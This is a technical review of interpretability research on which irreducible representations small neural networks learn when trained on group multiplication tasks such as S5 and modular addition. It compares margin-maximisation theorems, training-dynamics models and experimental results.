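In the simple S5 networks of Chughtai and colleagues, width had no noticeable effect on which irreps the networks learned. Wider networks should have learned standard-sign more often if the number of neurons an irrep needs were the deciding factor. However, the four S5 transformers, which have 512 neurons, did learn standard-sign as often as standard. The small networks that dropped the sign irrep for a larger one also suggest that irreps compete for neurons when there are few.

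He and colleagues offer a rival explanation for their S4 results, in which random starting weights favour irreps of higher dimension. This explanation cannot account for the preference for standard over standard-sign. In their theory, the quantity that drives a neuron's early training is a sum of products of its weights for a, b and ab. Multiplying each weight by the sign of its permutation leaves every product unchanged, since the sign of ab is the product of the signs of a and b. The multiplication also exchanges standard with standard-sign, so neurons that square their inputs must learn the two equally often.

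ReLU neurons lack this symmetry, which could, for example, affect whether a network learns the five-vector or the ten-vector circuit. But Wu and colleagues do not show how gradient descent would tend to produce the smaller one.

### Networks that depart from the account

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5, all with the same training pairs, and found that 45 departed from the ρ-set account in one of two ways.

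In some networks, u varies from neuron to neuron. The change of variables then fails, because the number inside the ReLU still depends on a and b separately. These networks have higher losses and larger weights than the others, so Wu and colleagues suspect that training got stuck in a poor solution. The different vectors u still all lie in one two-dimensional plane.

In other networks, some pairs (v, v′) have no neuron. The remaining neurons could still approximate the full sum, much as a function's values at selected points can approximate its integral, but this is speculation. One of the S5 networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained must have such gaps, because it has 128 neurons and complete circuits for the four representations it uses (sign, standard, standard-sign and 5d-a) would need at least 165.

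Missing pairs are more common in groups whose ρ-sets are large compared with the group. The account failed for 48% of the networks trained on S4 and 78% of those trained on A5. For A5, Wu and colleagues tried to make missing pairs rarer by doubling the number of neurons to 256 and reducing the weight decay, but this had little effect. The patterns within single neurons held for every group they examined whose irreps can all be written with real numbers, so the failures concern how neurons combine.

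For the 55 S5 networks that do fit, Wu and colleagues replaced all the trained weights with the circuit's exact values, and the loss fell in every case. The small differences between the trained and exact weights are therefore errors, not a further part of the method.

### Irreps that need complex numbers

Unlike S5, many groups have irreps that cannot be written with real matrices unless the matrices are made twice as large. Wu and colleagues examined such irreps only briefly. After doubling the matrices, they found that A, B and C usually had rank two instead of one. For quaternionic irreps, which also need doubling, the rank was four.

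They suggest that the networks run the same circuit with complex numbers and keep only the real part. The rank of two fits this, because doubling a complex matrix of rank one gives a real matrix of rank two. But they did not test whether the vectors form ρ-sets or whether the neurons cover all the pairs.

Complete coverage isn't feasible for cyclic groups. On C₁₁₃, the smallest ρ-set for any of the 56 rotations is a regular polygon with 113 corners, which gives 12,769 pairs, but the simple networks that learned this group had only 128 neurons.

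## Which representations would an ideal solution contain?

One way to explain which irreps networks learn is to ask which ones the best possible network would use. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines the best network as the one that separates right answers from wrong ones most widely for a given size of weights. It proves that each neuron of such a network uses a single irrep and that every nontrivial irrep appears. In the ReLU networks that researchers train on S5, each neuron also uses a single irrep, but some nontrivial irreps are missing. These networks most often use two irreps, and none of the 50 networks of Chughtai and colleagues used 6d.

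### Margin and weight penalties

For a pair of inputs, the margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. A network's margin is the smallest of these margins across the multiplication table. Doubling all the weights increases every margin in a network that answers correctly, so a fair comparison must use networks with the same norm, or total size of weights.

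Training with a penalty on large weights should lead to a large margin for a given norm, because weights that produce a larger margin for their size can reach a low loss with a smaller penalty. Wei, Lee and colleagues proved a precise version of this in 2019. As the strength of the penalty approaches zero, the normalised margins of the networks that minimise the loss plus the penalty approach the maximum. Their result applies to the weights that minimise this total, which gradient descent may not find.

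### The theorem

Morwani and colleagues make these assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer and no bias terms, and its neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. Neuron i adds Uᵢ(c) · [Lᵢ(a) + Rᵢ(b)]² to the logit of c.
- The L2,3 norm measures the size of the weights. It takes the ordinary length of each neuron's list of weights (360 numbers in S5), cubes these lengths, adds them up and takes the cube root. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of the squared lengths.
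- The margin covers the whole multiplication table.
- All the group's irreps are real.
- For every element g except the identity, the sum Σ d^1.5 · χ(g) over the nontrivial irreps is negative.
- The hidden layer has at least Σ 2d³ neurons, where the sum again runs over the nontrivial irreps. For S5 this is 1,190.

The largest possible margin is then

2 / (3 · √(3|G|) · Σ d^2.5),

or about 0.00013 for S5 when the norm is 1. In any network that reaches this margin, each neuron's three lists of weights lie in one nontrivial irrep, and every nontrivial irrep has at least one neuron.

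S5 only just meets the condition on characters. For a cycle of five objects, the six terms are 1, −8, −8, 0, 0 and 14.7, which add up to −0.3. In S6 the sum for such a cycle is 11, so the theorem does not apply.

### Why every irrep appears

The gap between the correct logit and a weighted average of the wrong logits is easier to analyse than the margin, because the average splits into contributions from separate neurons and the highest wrong logit does not. The average never exceeds the highest wrong logit, so this gap is an upper bound on the margin.

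A neuron's contribution to this gap is a sum with one term for each irrep. Each term is the product of three quantities, which come from the neuron's weights for a, b and c, so the best neurons use one irrep. If a neuron divided its squared length equally between two equally useful irreps, each would contribute (1/2)^1.5, or 35%, of what a single irrep could, for a total of 71%. The proof also requires the neuron's three coefficient matrices to have rank one and to align with each other, a pattern that Wu and colleagues later measured in ReLU networks.

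Which irrep is best depends on how the average weights the wrong answers. With equal weights, only sign neurons reach the maximum, and a network made of sign neurons cannot distinguish between even permutations. Morwani and colleagues therefore choose weights that make all the nontrivial irreps equally good. The weight for a wrong answer c is −Σ d^1.5 · χ(abc⁻¹), divided by Σ d^2.5. The condition on characters is needed because these weights must be positive.

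The last step is to build a network that reaches the upper bound. For each irrep of dimension d, the network computes χ(abc⁻¹) exactly, using two squared neurons for each of the character's d³ terms. It weights each character by d, so the correct answer has logit |G| − 1 and every wrong answer has logit −1. Since the wrong answers all have the same logit, their average equals their maximum and the bound is exact.

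Any other network with the maximum margin must also give all the wrong answers the same logit. A function that has one value for the right answer and a different value shared by all the wrong answers contains every nontrivial irrep. Since each neuron supplies only one irrep, the network needs neurons for every nontrivial irrep.

The construction gives most of its resources to the large irreps:

| Irrep | Neurons | Share of the cubed norm |
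|---|---|---|
| sign | 2 | 0.4% |
| standard | 128 | 12.1% |
| standard-sign | 128 | 12.1% |
| 5d-a | 250 | 21.1% |
| 5d-b | 250 | 21.1% |
| 6d | 432 | 33.3% |

This network implements GCR exactly, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer GCR to ρ-sets. Four of the circuits that Wu and colleagues describe also add up to the exact character of the standard irrep if they use perpendicular vectors u and squares in place of ReLUs. They reach the same margin with 100 neurons.

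### Experiments on symmetric groups

Morwani and colleagues trained networks that match the theorem's assumptions, with squared activations and a small penalty on the L2,3 norm:

| Group | Neurons | Neurons in the construction | Training steps | Penalty strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 30 | 18 | 50,000 | 10⁻⁷ |
| S4 | 200 | 126 | 50,000 | 10⁻⁷ |
| S5 | 2,000 | 1,190 | 75,000 | 10⁻⁵ |

The gradient shrinks exponentially as the loss falls, so the learning rate was repeatedly doubled to keep training from stalling. For S5, it rose from 0.05 to 12.8.

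In all three groups, the margin approached the predicted maximum. Morwani and colleagues plot its rise but don't report the size of the remaining gap. Every neuron ended up in a single irrep, and irreps of higher dimension had more neurons, as in the construction. The experiments show that gradient descent can come close to the ideal solution when the activation, norm and width all suit the theorem, but not that ordinary training does so.

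The irreps of most cyclic groups are not real, so Morwani and colleagues prove a separate theorem for addition modulo a prime p. Again, every frequency appears, and 4(p − 1) neurons are enough. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the result to sums of more than two numbers. A network with 2,944 neurons, trained to add four numbers modulo 47, used all 23 frequencies.

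### How much margin does a missing irrep cost?

The theorem shows that the best S5 network contains all six nontrivial irreps, but not how much worse a network with fewer would be. We can work this out from the same argument, which shows that adding s times an irrep's character to the logits requires a cubed norm of at least s · d^1.5, up to a constant that is the same for all irreps.

In a network with only the sign and standard irreps, the best combination is the standard character plus half the sign character. The correct answer then leads by 3 over candidates that differ from it by either one swap or a three-object cycle. The cost is 8 + 0.5 = 8.5, so the lead per unit of cost is 0.353. With all six irreps, the lead is 120 and the cost is 265, which gives 0.453. The pair therefore reaches 78% of the maximum margin.

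| Irreps the network may use | Largest margin, relative to the maximum |
|---|---|
| all six | 100% |
| all except 6d | 97.5% |
| standard-sign and the 5d irrep with a six-vector ρ-set | 97.5% |
| standard-sign | 83% |
| sign and standard | 78% |
| 6d | 75% |
| standard | 55% |

The 6d irrep accounts for a third of the ideal network's cubed norm but adds very little to its margin. For squared neurons, the logits grow with the cube of the weights, so a network without 6d can match the ideal margin with weights less than 1% larger. A network with only sign and standard needs weights about 9% larger. Trained networks therefore depart only slightly from the optimum by omitting 6d.

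The preference for standard over standard-sign is harder to reconcile with the theory. Standard-sign alone has a larger margin than sign and standard together, and adding one particular 5d irrep brings the margin almost to the maximum. If networks learned the pair of irreps with the largest margin, they would learn standard-sign and that 5d irrep.

For groups that fail the condition on characters, Morwani and colleagues describe a more general version of the theorem, in which the ideal network may contain only some of the irreps. For example, the best network for A5 uses the two three-dimensional irreps and the standard irrep, with their characters in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1. The correct answer scores 16 and the wrong answers score 1 or −4. The network leaves out the five-dimensional irrep because including it would make the solution worse overall.

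The eight published A5 networks partly match this. They used the three-dimensional irreps most often and 5d-a least often, but the ideal network would not use 5d-a at all.

In S6, the ideal network contains only irreps of dimension 5 and 10, though a network with only those of dimension 5 can reach 98% of the maximum margin. All eight published S6 networks used irreps of dimension 5, and the only other irrep any of them used was sign. The agreement between ideal and trained networks on both groups is suggestive, but it rests on few runs, and the calculations assume squared neurons and the L2,3 norm.

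### Why trained ReLU networks differ from the ideal

The S5 networks of Chughtai and colleagues differ in several ways from those the theorem covers. Morwani and colleagues did not train ReLU networks on S5, so their work does not show which difference matters. Evidence from cyclic groups narrows the possibilities somewhat.

The differences in activation and norm partly cancel. Doubling all of a squared neuron's weights multiplies its output by eight, so the proof uses cubed lengths. Doubling a ReLU neuron's weights multiplies its output by four, so the corresponding norm uses squared lengths, as ordinary weight decay does. When the norm matches the activation in this way, splitting one neuron into several smaller copies with the same total output does not change the penalty. With squared neurons and ordinary weight decay, splitting would increase the penalty, which favours a few strong neurons.

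Morwani and colleagues tested ReLUs with a penalty on squared lengths only for addition modulo 71, with 500 neurons. The neurons spread almost evenly over the frequencies, although a typical neuron had only about 90% of its power at a single frequency, compared with almost 100% for squared neurons. So ReLUs and ordinary weight decay do not always lead to a small set of irreps. But the result may not carry over to S5, because symmetry makes all 35 frequencies equally easy to use, which is not true of the irreps of S5.

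The simple S5 networks have 128 neurons, far fewer than the 1,190 in the construction, but the construction sets only an upper limit on how many neurons a network needs. *Symmetry without a manifold* (Kam, Bessafi and Cadet, 2026) trained squared networks of 8 to 128 neurons on cyclic groups. An exact construction for addition modulo 47 takes 184 neurons, but the trained networks needed only about 31 to answer 90% of unseen pairs correctly.

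Width did affect how many frequencies these networks used. Kam and colleagues found that the effective number was roughly what they would expect if each neuron picked a frequency at random. With h neurons and K available frequencies, it is about

hK / (h + K − 1).

For 128 neurons and the 56 frequencies of C₁₁₃, this gives 39. The simple ReLU networks of Chughtai and colleagues had the same width but used only 10 to 15, even counting very weak frequencies. Both teams used AdamW with ordinary weight decay, so neither width nor the norm alone explains the difference. Kam and colleagues suggest that squared activations make it easy for a network to use many frequencies.

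Width had no noticeable effect in the S5 networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained, which is some evidence against width as the explanation. But even their widest network was much narrower than the one Morwani and colleagues trained.

The networks of Chughtai and colleagues have separate embeddings, so their input weights are the product of two tables, and weight decay shrinks both. For a fixed product, the smallest possible weight-decay penalty is proportional to the sum of the product's singular values. This favours low-rank products, which makes the six-dimensional representation less favourable. The theorem's networks have no separate embeddings. Training otherwise identical S5 networks with and without them would test this explanation.

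**Training data.** The theorem covers the whole multiplication table, but the S5 networks are trained on only 40% of it. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) shows that networks with squared neurons can memorise instead of learning general features when they have too little data. Networks that answer unseen pairs correctly have not merely memorised, but training on a partial table could still favour some irreps over others.

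Gradient descent may settle on a solution that no small change improves, even if a better one exists. Morwani and colleagues cite a 2019 theorem by Lyu and Li, which guarantees only that the weights approach a point satisfying the necessary conditions for a maximum margin. Once a network answers correctly with two irreps, adding more also does little to reduce the loss. The main S5 network's loss is already so close to zero that a wider margin could hardly lower it.

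The theorem also assumes that weight decay approaches zero. With stronger weight decay, a network that uses fewer irreps might be the true optimum. Kam and colleagues report that Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue this for modular addition. In their argument, using every frequency lowers the loss by a bounded amount, while a solution with few dimensions reduces the weight penalty by an amount that grows with p. Kam and colleagues' own networks nevertheless came closer to using every frequency as their width increased.

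A theorem about the largest margin cannot give the probabilities sought in Levine's open problem, because the theorem does not describe how training leads from random starting weights to one solution rather than another.

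## How does training choose a representation for each neuron?

The network with the largest margin contains a fixed set of irreps, but gradient descent starts from random weights and may reach a different network. Three papers from 2026 study the training process. In one, He and colleagues ask which irrep each neuron ends up with. Marchetti and colleagues study the order in which a network learns its irreps, and Jeong and colleagues try to compute the result of training before it begins.

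### Competition within one neuron

He and colleagues simplify training so that they can study each neuron alone. The neurons square their inputs, and training covers the whole multiplication table. Each neuron's three weight vectors, L, R and U, keep a fixed length, so only their directions change, and a separate factor scales the neuron's output. In the first stage of training, this factor is constant and tiny, which keeps all the logits near zero. In the second stage, they freeze the directions and let the factor grow, which makes the network more confident without changing its irreps.

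When the logits are near zero, the network gives every candidate almost the same probability. To a close approximation, the loss then depends only on the correct answer's logit minus the average logit over all candidates. Each neuron adds its own amount to this difference, so each neuron trains independently of the others.

A squared neuron computes

[L(a) + R(b)]² = L(a)² + R(b)² + 2L(a)R(b).

Over the whole table, the first two terms raise the correct answer no more than the average candidate. Only the last term matters, so training increases the quantity

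E = Σ L(a) · R(b) · U(ab),

where the sum runs over all pairs of inputs and U has its average removed. In terms of the coefficient matrices F for each irrep, E is proportional to

Σ d · tr[F_U(ρ)* F_R(ρ) F_L(ρ)],

where the sum runs over the nontrivial irreps and the star marks the conjugate transpose. No term mixes two irreps. An irrep's three matrices therefore make one another grow, and the irreps affect each other only through the fixed length of the weight lists. When one irrep's part grows, the others have to shrink.

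For an abelian group, the coefficients are single complex numbers, each with a magnitude and a phase. He and colleagues use one embedding for both inputs in this case. If the input and output coefficients of each irrep start with equal magnitudes and matching phases, a single number x describes the irrep's strength in the neuron. In suitable units of time, it changes at the rate

dx/dt = x² − Sx,

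where S is the sum of the cubes of all the irreps' strengths. S is the same for every irrep, so if two irreps have strengths x and y, their ratio x/y grows at the relative rate x − y. The stronger irrep pulls further ahead, and its lead makes it pull ahead faster.

For example, suppose a neuron for addition modulo 15 starts with strength 0.8 at frequency 1 and 0.6 at frequency 2, with nothing at the other frequencies. The squares add up to 1, as the fixed length requires, and S is 0.512 + 0.216 = 0.728. At first, frequency 1 grows at the rate 0.64 − 0.728 × 0.8 = 0.058, while frequency 2 changes at the rate 0.36 − 0.728 × 0.6 = −0.077. Solving the equation gives the rest of the contest:

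| Time | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 1.33 |
| 1.30 | 0.894 | 0.447 | 2 |
| 2.47 | 0.970 | 0.243 | 4 |
| 3.59 | 0.995 | 0.100 | 10 |
| 5.99 | 1.000 | 0.010 | 100 |

A smaller lead gives the same result more slowly. If frequency 1 started only 1% stronger than frequency 2, the ratio would reach 10 at time 8.36 instead of 3.59. Exactly equal strengths would stay equal, but any difference between them would grow.

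The proof for general finite groups relies on the same kind of instability. He and colleagues show that mixtures of irreps are either unstable in this way or reachable only from a set of starting weights with probability zero. A neuron with random starting weights therefore ends in a single irrep, together with its complex conjugate if that is a different irrep. They checked this on a non-abelian group of 21 elements. The network reached perfect accuracy, and each of the 20 neurons they display settled on one such irrep or pair.

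The theorem describes training on the approximate loss for an unlimited time, but the bound on the approximation's error covers only a limited time. The bound remains useful for longer when the scale factor is smaller.

The phases of random starting weights do not usually match. The growth term x² is then multiplied by the cosine of the mismatch, which training gradually removes. An irrep that starts almost exactly out of phase shrinks at first, so a weaker irrep can overtake it. The irrep that the neuron learns therefore depends on both the magnitudes and the phases in its starting weights. This kind of training is deterministic, so the starting weights are the only source of randomness.

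### Why are all frequencies equally likely to win?

He and colleagues draw each list of starting weights so that every direction is equally likely. Splitting the list into frequencies only changes the coordinates, so exchanging a neuron's coefficients at frequencies 1 and 3 gives another neuron that was just as likely to occur. The training equations treat all frequencies alike, so the second neuron develops as the first does, with the two frequencies exchanged. If frequency 1 comes to dominate the first neuron, frequency 3 comes to dominate the second, so the two frequencies are equally likely to dominate.

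This exchange works because it leaves E unchanged, not because it relabels the group's elements. On C₁₅, frequency 1 is faithful and frequency 3 is not, so no automorphism turns one into the other. A loss that depended on the weights in a more complicated way could favour one of the two frequencies.

The theorem applies to abelian groups with an odd number of elements, such as C₁₁₃. An abelian group with an even number of elements, such as C₁₁₈, has at least one nontrivial irrep whose values are all +1 or −1. The exchange argument does not cover such an irrep because it has one real coefficient, while the others have coefficients with real and imaginary parts. He and colleagues leave open both this case and non-abelian groups.

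When every frequency has an equal share of the neurons, the logits approach 2 for the correct answer, 1 for the result of combining each input with itself, and 0 for everything else, apart from a constant. For 4 + 6 modulo 15, the logit approaches 2 for 10, and 1 for both 8 (4 + 4) and 12 (6 + 6). These two smaller peaks come from the terms L(a)² and R(b)², which do not cancel when the inputs share an embedding.

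Kam and colleagues trained networks under less idealised conditions, using AdamW and holding out half of the table. Their model of random frequency choice, which has no adjustable parameters, explained 90.7% of the variance in how many frequencies the networks used. In their cyclic groups of prime order, relabelling the elements already makes all frequencies equally likely, so the result mainly supports the other part of the theory, that neurons choose independently. It suggests that this independence does not require tiny logits or training on the whole table.

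Kam and colleagues also found that weight decay caused each neuron to concentrate on one frequency. The training setup of He and colleagues has no weight decay, but it fixes the length of each weight list.

### Why do S5 networks have preferences?

The uniformity theorem does not cover S5, which is not abelian, so the unequal frequencies of S5's irreps do not contradict the theorem. An explanation of these frequencies has to account for preferences between irreps of different dimensions and also between standard and standard-sign, which both have dimension 4.

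In this theory, an irrep's dimension has two opposing effects on whether a neuron learns it. Larger irreps start with a larger share of the neuron's weights, on average 30% for the 6d irrep but less than 1% for the sign irrep. But the largest E a neuron can reach in a single real irrep is proportional to 1/√d, which favours small irreps. The first effect was stronger in the S4 network of He and colleagues, but they have no theorem for how often neurons learn each irrep in a non-abelian group.

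The exchange argument still works for irreps of equal dimension in S5, where all the irreps are real. Squared neurons must therefore learn 5d-a and 5d-b equally often, and standard and standard-sign equally often. The ReLU networks' preference for standard has to come from something not included in the theory.

The difference in activation function can produce a preference in the right direction. Take a coset neuron with input weights 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and with output weights of −4/5 inside its coset and 1/5 outside it. Multiplying every weight by the sign of its permutation turns this standard neuron into a standard-sign neuron of the same size. While the logits are tiny, training increases the neuron's contribution to the correct answer's logit minus its contribution to the average candidate's. Averaged over the multiplication table, this difference is:

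| Activation | Standard neuron | Standard-sign neuron |
|---|---|---|
| square | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| ReLU | 0.32 | 0.24 |

With square activations, the two neurons are equally useful. With ReLUs, the standard neuron is a third more useful, because a ReLU's output includes the term ½ max(|L(a)|, |R(b)|). This term cannot be written as a function of a plus a function of b, so it does not drop out, whereas L(a)² and R(b)² do. It adds 0.08 for the standard neuron and nothing for the standard-sign one. The calculation compares a single pair of neurons, so it does not give the probability that random starting weights lead to either irrep.

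The other simplifying assumptions are less promising explanations:

- **Loss and small logits.** Once the logits are large, the cross-entropy loss used in these experiments also depends on which wrong answers score well. With squared neurons, this would favour standard-sign, since its correct answer leads by 3 instead of 2. The observed preference is the opposite.
- **Full data.** A particular training set could favour either irrep, but there is no obvious reason why random training sets should keep favouring standard. In the experiments of Jeong and colleagues, changing the training set did not change which subspace the network reached.

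The squared activation is therefore the assumption most likely to remove the preference for the standard representation. Training S5 networks that differ only in their activation function would test this.

### Learning one irrep at a time

He et al. keep every neuron's weights at a fixed length, so their theory cannot show which neurons become important first. Marchetti et al. let the weights grow from almost zero. They also study longer products, where the network must multiply a sequence of k elements. The activation is a polynomial of degree k (a square when k = 2), and the loss is the squared error over all sequences.

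Marchetti and colleagues give the network each group element as a list of numbers, which they make by shuffling one fixed list, the encoding, according to the group. One-hot inputs are a special case. The researchers subtract the encoding's average from each of its entries because their network has no bias terms.

Learning proceeds in rounds. Most neurons start out dormant, with weights so small that they hardly affect the output. Each dormant neuron slowly turns towards the direction that would best reduce the remaining error. The neurons that reach this direction then grow suddenly and correct the part of the error that belongs to their irrep, so the remaining dormant neurons turn towards another irrep. The loss falls in steps, with a long plateau before each drop.

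Marchetti and colleagues prove that the next irrep in each round is the one with the highest score,

s^(k+1) / (C · d)^((k−1)/2),

where s is the largest singular value of the encoding's coefficient matrix for that irrep, and C is 1 for a real irrep and 2 otherwise. To extend this result from one round to the whole of training, they assume that neurons stay in their irrep once they have started growing. In their experiments, this was approximately true, especially with very small starting weights.

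For products of two elements and real irreps, the score is s³/√d. The choice of encoding can therefore change how the irreps rank. The sign irrep ranks above the standard irrep when s is the same for both, but the standard irrep ranks higher if its s is more than 26% larger.

With one-hot inputs, s is 1 for every nontrivial irrep, so only the dimension and type matter. In S5, where all irreps are real, the scores are:

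| Irrep | Product of two elements | Product of five elements |
|---|---|---|
| sign | 1 | 1 |
| standard and standard-sign | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| 5d-a and 5d-b | 0.45 | 0.040 |
| 6d | 0.41 | 0.028 |

Networks learn smaller irreps first, and longer products strengthen the effect. Marchetti and colleagues tested this on D₃, the group of six symmetries of an equilateral triangle, with products of two to five elements. The network learned the one-dimensional sign irrep before the two-dimensional rotation irrep, and the delay between them grew with the length of the product. They also changed the size of the starting weights for each length, so length may not be the only cause of the longer delays.

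They present their result as a form of strong universality, in which networks learn irreps in order of dimension, and argue that the effect is too subtle to see easily in products of two elements. The networks of Chughtai and colleagues partly fit the theory. The sign irrep appears early in S5, as the theory predicts, but the two A5 networks that learned 5d-a before any three-dimensional irrep do not fit, because the three-dimensional irreps have a higher score (0.58 compared with 0.45).

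The theory also leaves open the choice between standard and standard-sign. Marchetti and colleagues assume that no two scores are equal, but with one-hot inputs these two irreps have the same score. Differences in dimension therefore cannot explain why some S5 runs learn one and some learn the other.

In this theory, a wide enough network eventually learns every irrep in the encoding, because squared error penalises each missing one. On S5 with one-hot inputs, leaving out 6d would keep the loss at 30% of its starting value. Cross-entropy penalises missing irreps much less once a network answers correctly. The choice of loss may therefore affect how many irreps a network learns, even if it does not explain the preference for standard.

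This order is compatible with He and colleagues' S4 result, in which large irreps ended up with more neurons, because a small irrep with few neurons can still come first if those neurons grow fastest.

Marchetti and colleagues also tried other activation functions on a cyclic group. For products of two elements, ReLU networks learned the irreps in a similar order to networks with a squared activation. Networks with tanh, an S-shaped function, seemed to learn several irreps at about the same time. The Taylor expansion of tanh around zero has no squared term, so the mechanism in the theorem is missing.

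### What does depth change for longer products?

A network with one hidden layer has to combine all k elements at once. The construction of Marchetti and colleagues uses

(k + 1) · 2^k · Σ d^(k+1)

neurons, where the sum runs over the nontrivial irreps, with each conjugate pair counted once. For S5, this is 7,140 neurons for products of two elements, 97,888 for three and about 1.3 million for four. These numbers are upper limits, but some exponential growth is unavoidable with this approach. When the activation is a k-th power, writing the product of k numbers as a sum of such powers takes at least 2^(k−1) of them.

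They tested this by training 2,205 networks on cyclic groups, using 21 group sizes, 21 widths and products of two to six elements. The width needed for a low loss grew with the group's size and the product's length, in line with the formula for cyclic groups.

The product doesn't depend on how the elements are bracketed, so deeper networks can multiply them two at a time. A recurrent network, which applies the same weights at every step, can multiply the first two elements, then multiply the result by the third, and so on. On S5, 7,140 hidden neurons are enough for a product of any length. A feedforward network can instead multiply neighbouring pairs in parallel. For eight elements, it computes four products in the first layer, two in the second and one in the third.

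In both constructions, each irrep has its own part of the network. Depth therefore changes how many neurons the network needs but does not determine which irrep a neuron uses. Marchetti and colleagues prove that these solutions exist, but not that training finds them. In recurrent networks trained on products of two cyclic groups, they found that irreps appeared one at a time and that hidden weights mostly connected neurons of the same irrep, as in their construction.

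### Computing the destination before training

Jeong and colleagues work with the usual ReLU network, trained on part of the S5 table. They compute where its embeddings should end up from the multiplication table alone, without using any trained weights:

1. Use the characters to compute each irrep's part of the 120-dimensional space of functions on the group.
2. Keep only sets of irreps that are faithful, meaning that together they distinguish all the elements.
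3. Include the whole part for each irrep, with all d² dimensions.
4. Choose the faithful set with the fewest dimensions.

Jeong and colleagues call the complete subspace of a faithful set a "right subspace", and the smallest one the minimal right subspace. They consider only whole irreps because of a symmetry of the task. Multiplying a on the left and b on the right by fixed elements multiplies the answer ab by the same elements on the same sides. They prove that the only subspaces preserved by all such changes are those made of complete irreps. Gradient descent does not have to respect this symmetry, so experiments are needed to show whether trained networks end up in these subspaces.

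For S5, the method leaves two candidates, standard and standard-sign, with 16 dimensions each. Twenty networks trained in the normal way ended with a median of 90.5% of their embeddings' squared length in one of these subspaces, up from 13.3% at the start. In all 20 runs it was standard, the same irrep as in the coset circuits that Stander and colleagues had found. If the two had been equally likely in each run, the chance of all 20 agreeing would have been about 1 in 524,000.

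The prediction is less accurate for individual networks than the median suggests. Eight of the 20 ended with only 33–58% of their embeddings in the predicted subspace, yet generalised fully. The rest must lie in other irreps, which the method does not predict. In earlier S5 networks, these additions often included 5d-a or 5d-b. The method does not predict the sign irrep either, although at step 10,000 sign accounted for 96% of the part of the logits that follows the group's structure.

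In other groups, more representations are often tied. S6 has four faithful irreps of dimension 5, each occupying 25 dimensions. On C₁₁₃, all 56 frequencies are faithful and each occupies two dimensions, so the method ranks them equally.

Jeong and colleagues also changed the embeddings to test whether the subspace matters for generalisation. When they confined the embeddings to the minimal right subspace, the median network reached 95% accuracy on unseen pairs at step 150 instead of step 64,050. When they confined the embeddings to a random subspace of the same size, the networks could not fit their training examples.

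When Jeong and colleagues instead allowed only unfaithful irreps, the networks could not generalise. A network that receives only the sign of each input can at best narrow the answer to the 60 permutations with the right sign, so its accuracy over the whole table is at most 1/60. For one training split, with the output weights restricted in the same way, they calculated that 149 of the 8,640 test answers would be correct. All ten networks got exactly 149 right. This confirms the calculation but does not show how an unrestricted network finds the standard irrep.

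### Starting weights or training split?

The training split affects how long S5 networks take to generalise, but apparently not which irrep they learn. Across five random splits, the median time ranged from about 73,000 to 85,000 steps, and the irrep stayed the same.

The starting weights also affect the time. Jeong and colleagues rotated the starting embeddings so that a larger share of them lay in the right subspace, and the delay became shorter. They fitted the results with the formula

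time = t₀ + C · (starting share)^(−p),

where t₀, C and p are constants. Using only the rotated networks, the formula predicted a median of 63,158 steps for the ordinary ones, within 1.4% of the actual figure. Rotating the embeddings towards a random subspace made no difference. The formula itself is less certain than this agreement suggests, because the fitted value of p changed from 3.2 to 4.4 with a second set of seeds.

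Standard won over standard-sign even when normal variation in the starting weights gave standard-sign the larger share. Jeong and colleagues reversed the result by adding more standard-sign to the starting embeddings. Raising its share from 13.3% to 15% made it win in three of ten runs, and raising it to 18% made it win in all ten.

Such large shares almost never occur by chance. Each embedding stores 256 numbers for every element, and if the starting numbers are independent, an irrep's share of the whole embedding typically differs from 13.3% by only about 0.3 percentage points. In a single list of 120 weights, the typical difference is about 4 percentage points. Starting weights can therefore determine which irrep one neuron learns, as in the theory of He and colleagues, but they are too evenly balanced across a whole ReLU network to overcome a consistent preference for the standard irrep.

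### How far can the choice be predicted?

In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues left the choice of irreps largely unexplained. For neurons with squared activations and tiny outputs, trained on the full multiplication table, we can now predict which irrep each neuron will learn by solving the training equations from its starting weights. If the phases match and the group is abelian with an odd number of elements, the largest coefficient is enough to identify the irrep. The overall distribution is predictable even without the starting weights. For example, a wide network on C₁₁₃ will have about equal numbers of neurons at all 56 frequencies.

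For the ReLU networks that started the debate, the best forecast for S5 is that the network will learn sign early and standard later. Predicting standard would have been right for all 20 networks trained by Jeong and colleagues, but that prediction is based on observations of earlier networks, and Jeong and colleagues say they do not know why their networks always learn standard. The prediction also fails for some other designs. Two of the four S5 transformers trained by Chughtai and colleagues learned standard-sign instead of standard.

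None of the three papers predicts which further irreps a particular ReLU network will add, or which 10 to 15 frequencies it will use on C₁₁₃. In that group, symmetry rules out any general preference for one frequency, so a prediction would have to use the starting weights or the training split. It would also have to account for how ReLUs link a frequency to its double, which the equations for squared neurons leave out.

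## What do cyclic groups show about the dispute?

C₁₁₃, the group of addition modulo 113, is the hardest case for the coset account. The size of a subgroup divides the size of the group, and 113 is prime, so the only subgroups are the whole group and the identity alone. The whole group has one coset, so knowing that the answer lies in it doesn't help. Each coset of the identity subgroup is a single element, so detecting the right one means solving the problem itself. Networks still learn C₁₁₃, so they must use a method that doesn't depend on exact cosets.

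### The Fourier algorithm

Nanda and colleagues described such a method in 2023, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and found waves at a few frequencies in its weights. For a frequency k, write ω = 2πk/113. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up cos(ωa), sin(ωa), cos(ωb) and sin(ωb).
2. Combine them into cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb) and sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb).
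3. Give each candidate c the score cos(ω(a + b))cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b))sin(ωc), which equals cos(ω(a + b − c)).

This is GCR with rotation matrices, and the score is half the character.

The correct answer scores 1 at every frequency, but at any single frequency two wrong answers score 0.9985. Several frequencies together separate them. For 50 + 40, the frequencies 16, 30 and 56, which one of the published transformers used, give these scores if they have equal weight:

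| Frequencies | Score of 90 | Best wrong answers | Their score | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 83 and 97 | 0.9985 | 0.0015 |
| 16 and 30 | 2 | 26 and 41 | 1.924 | 0.076 |
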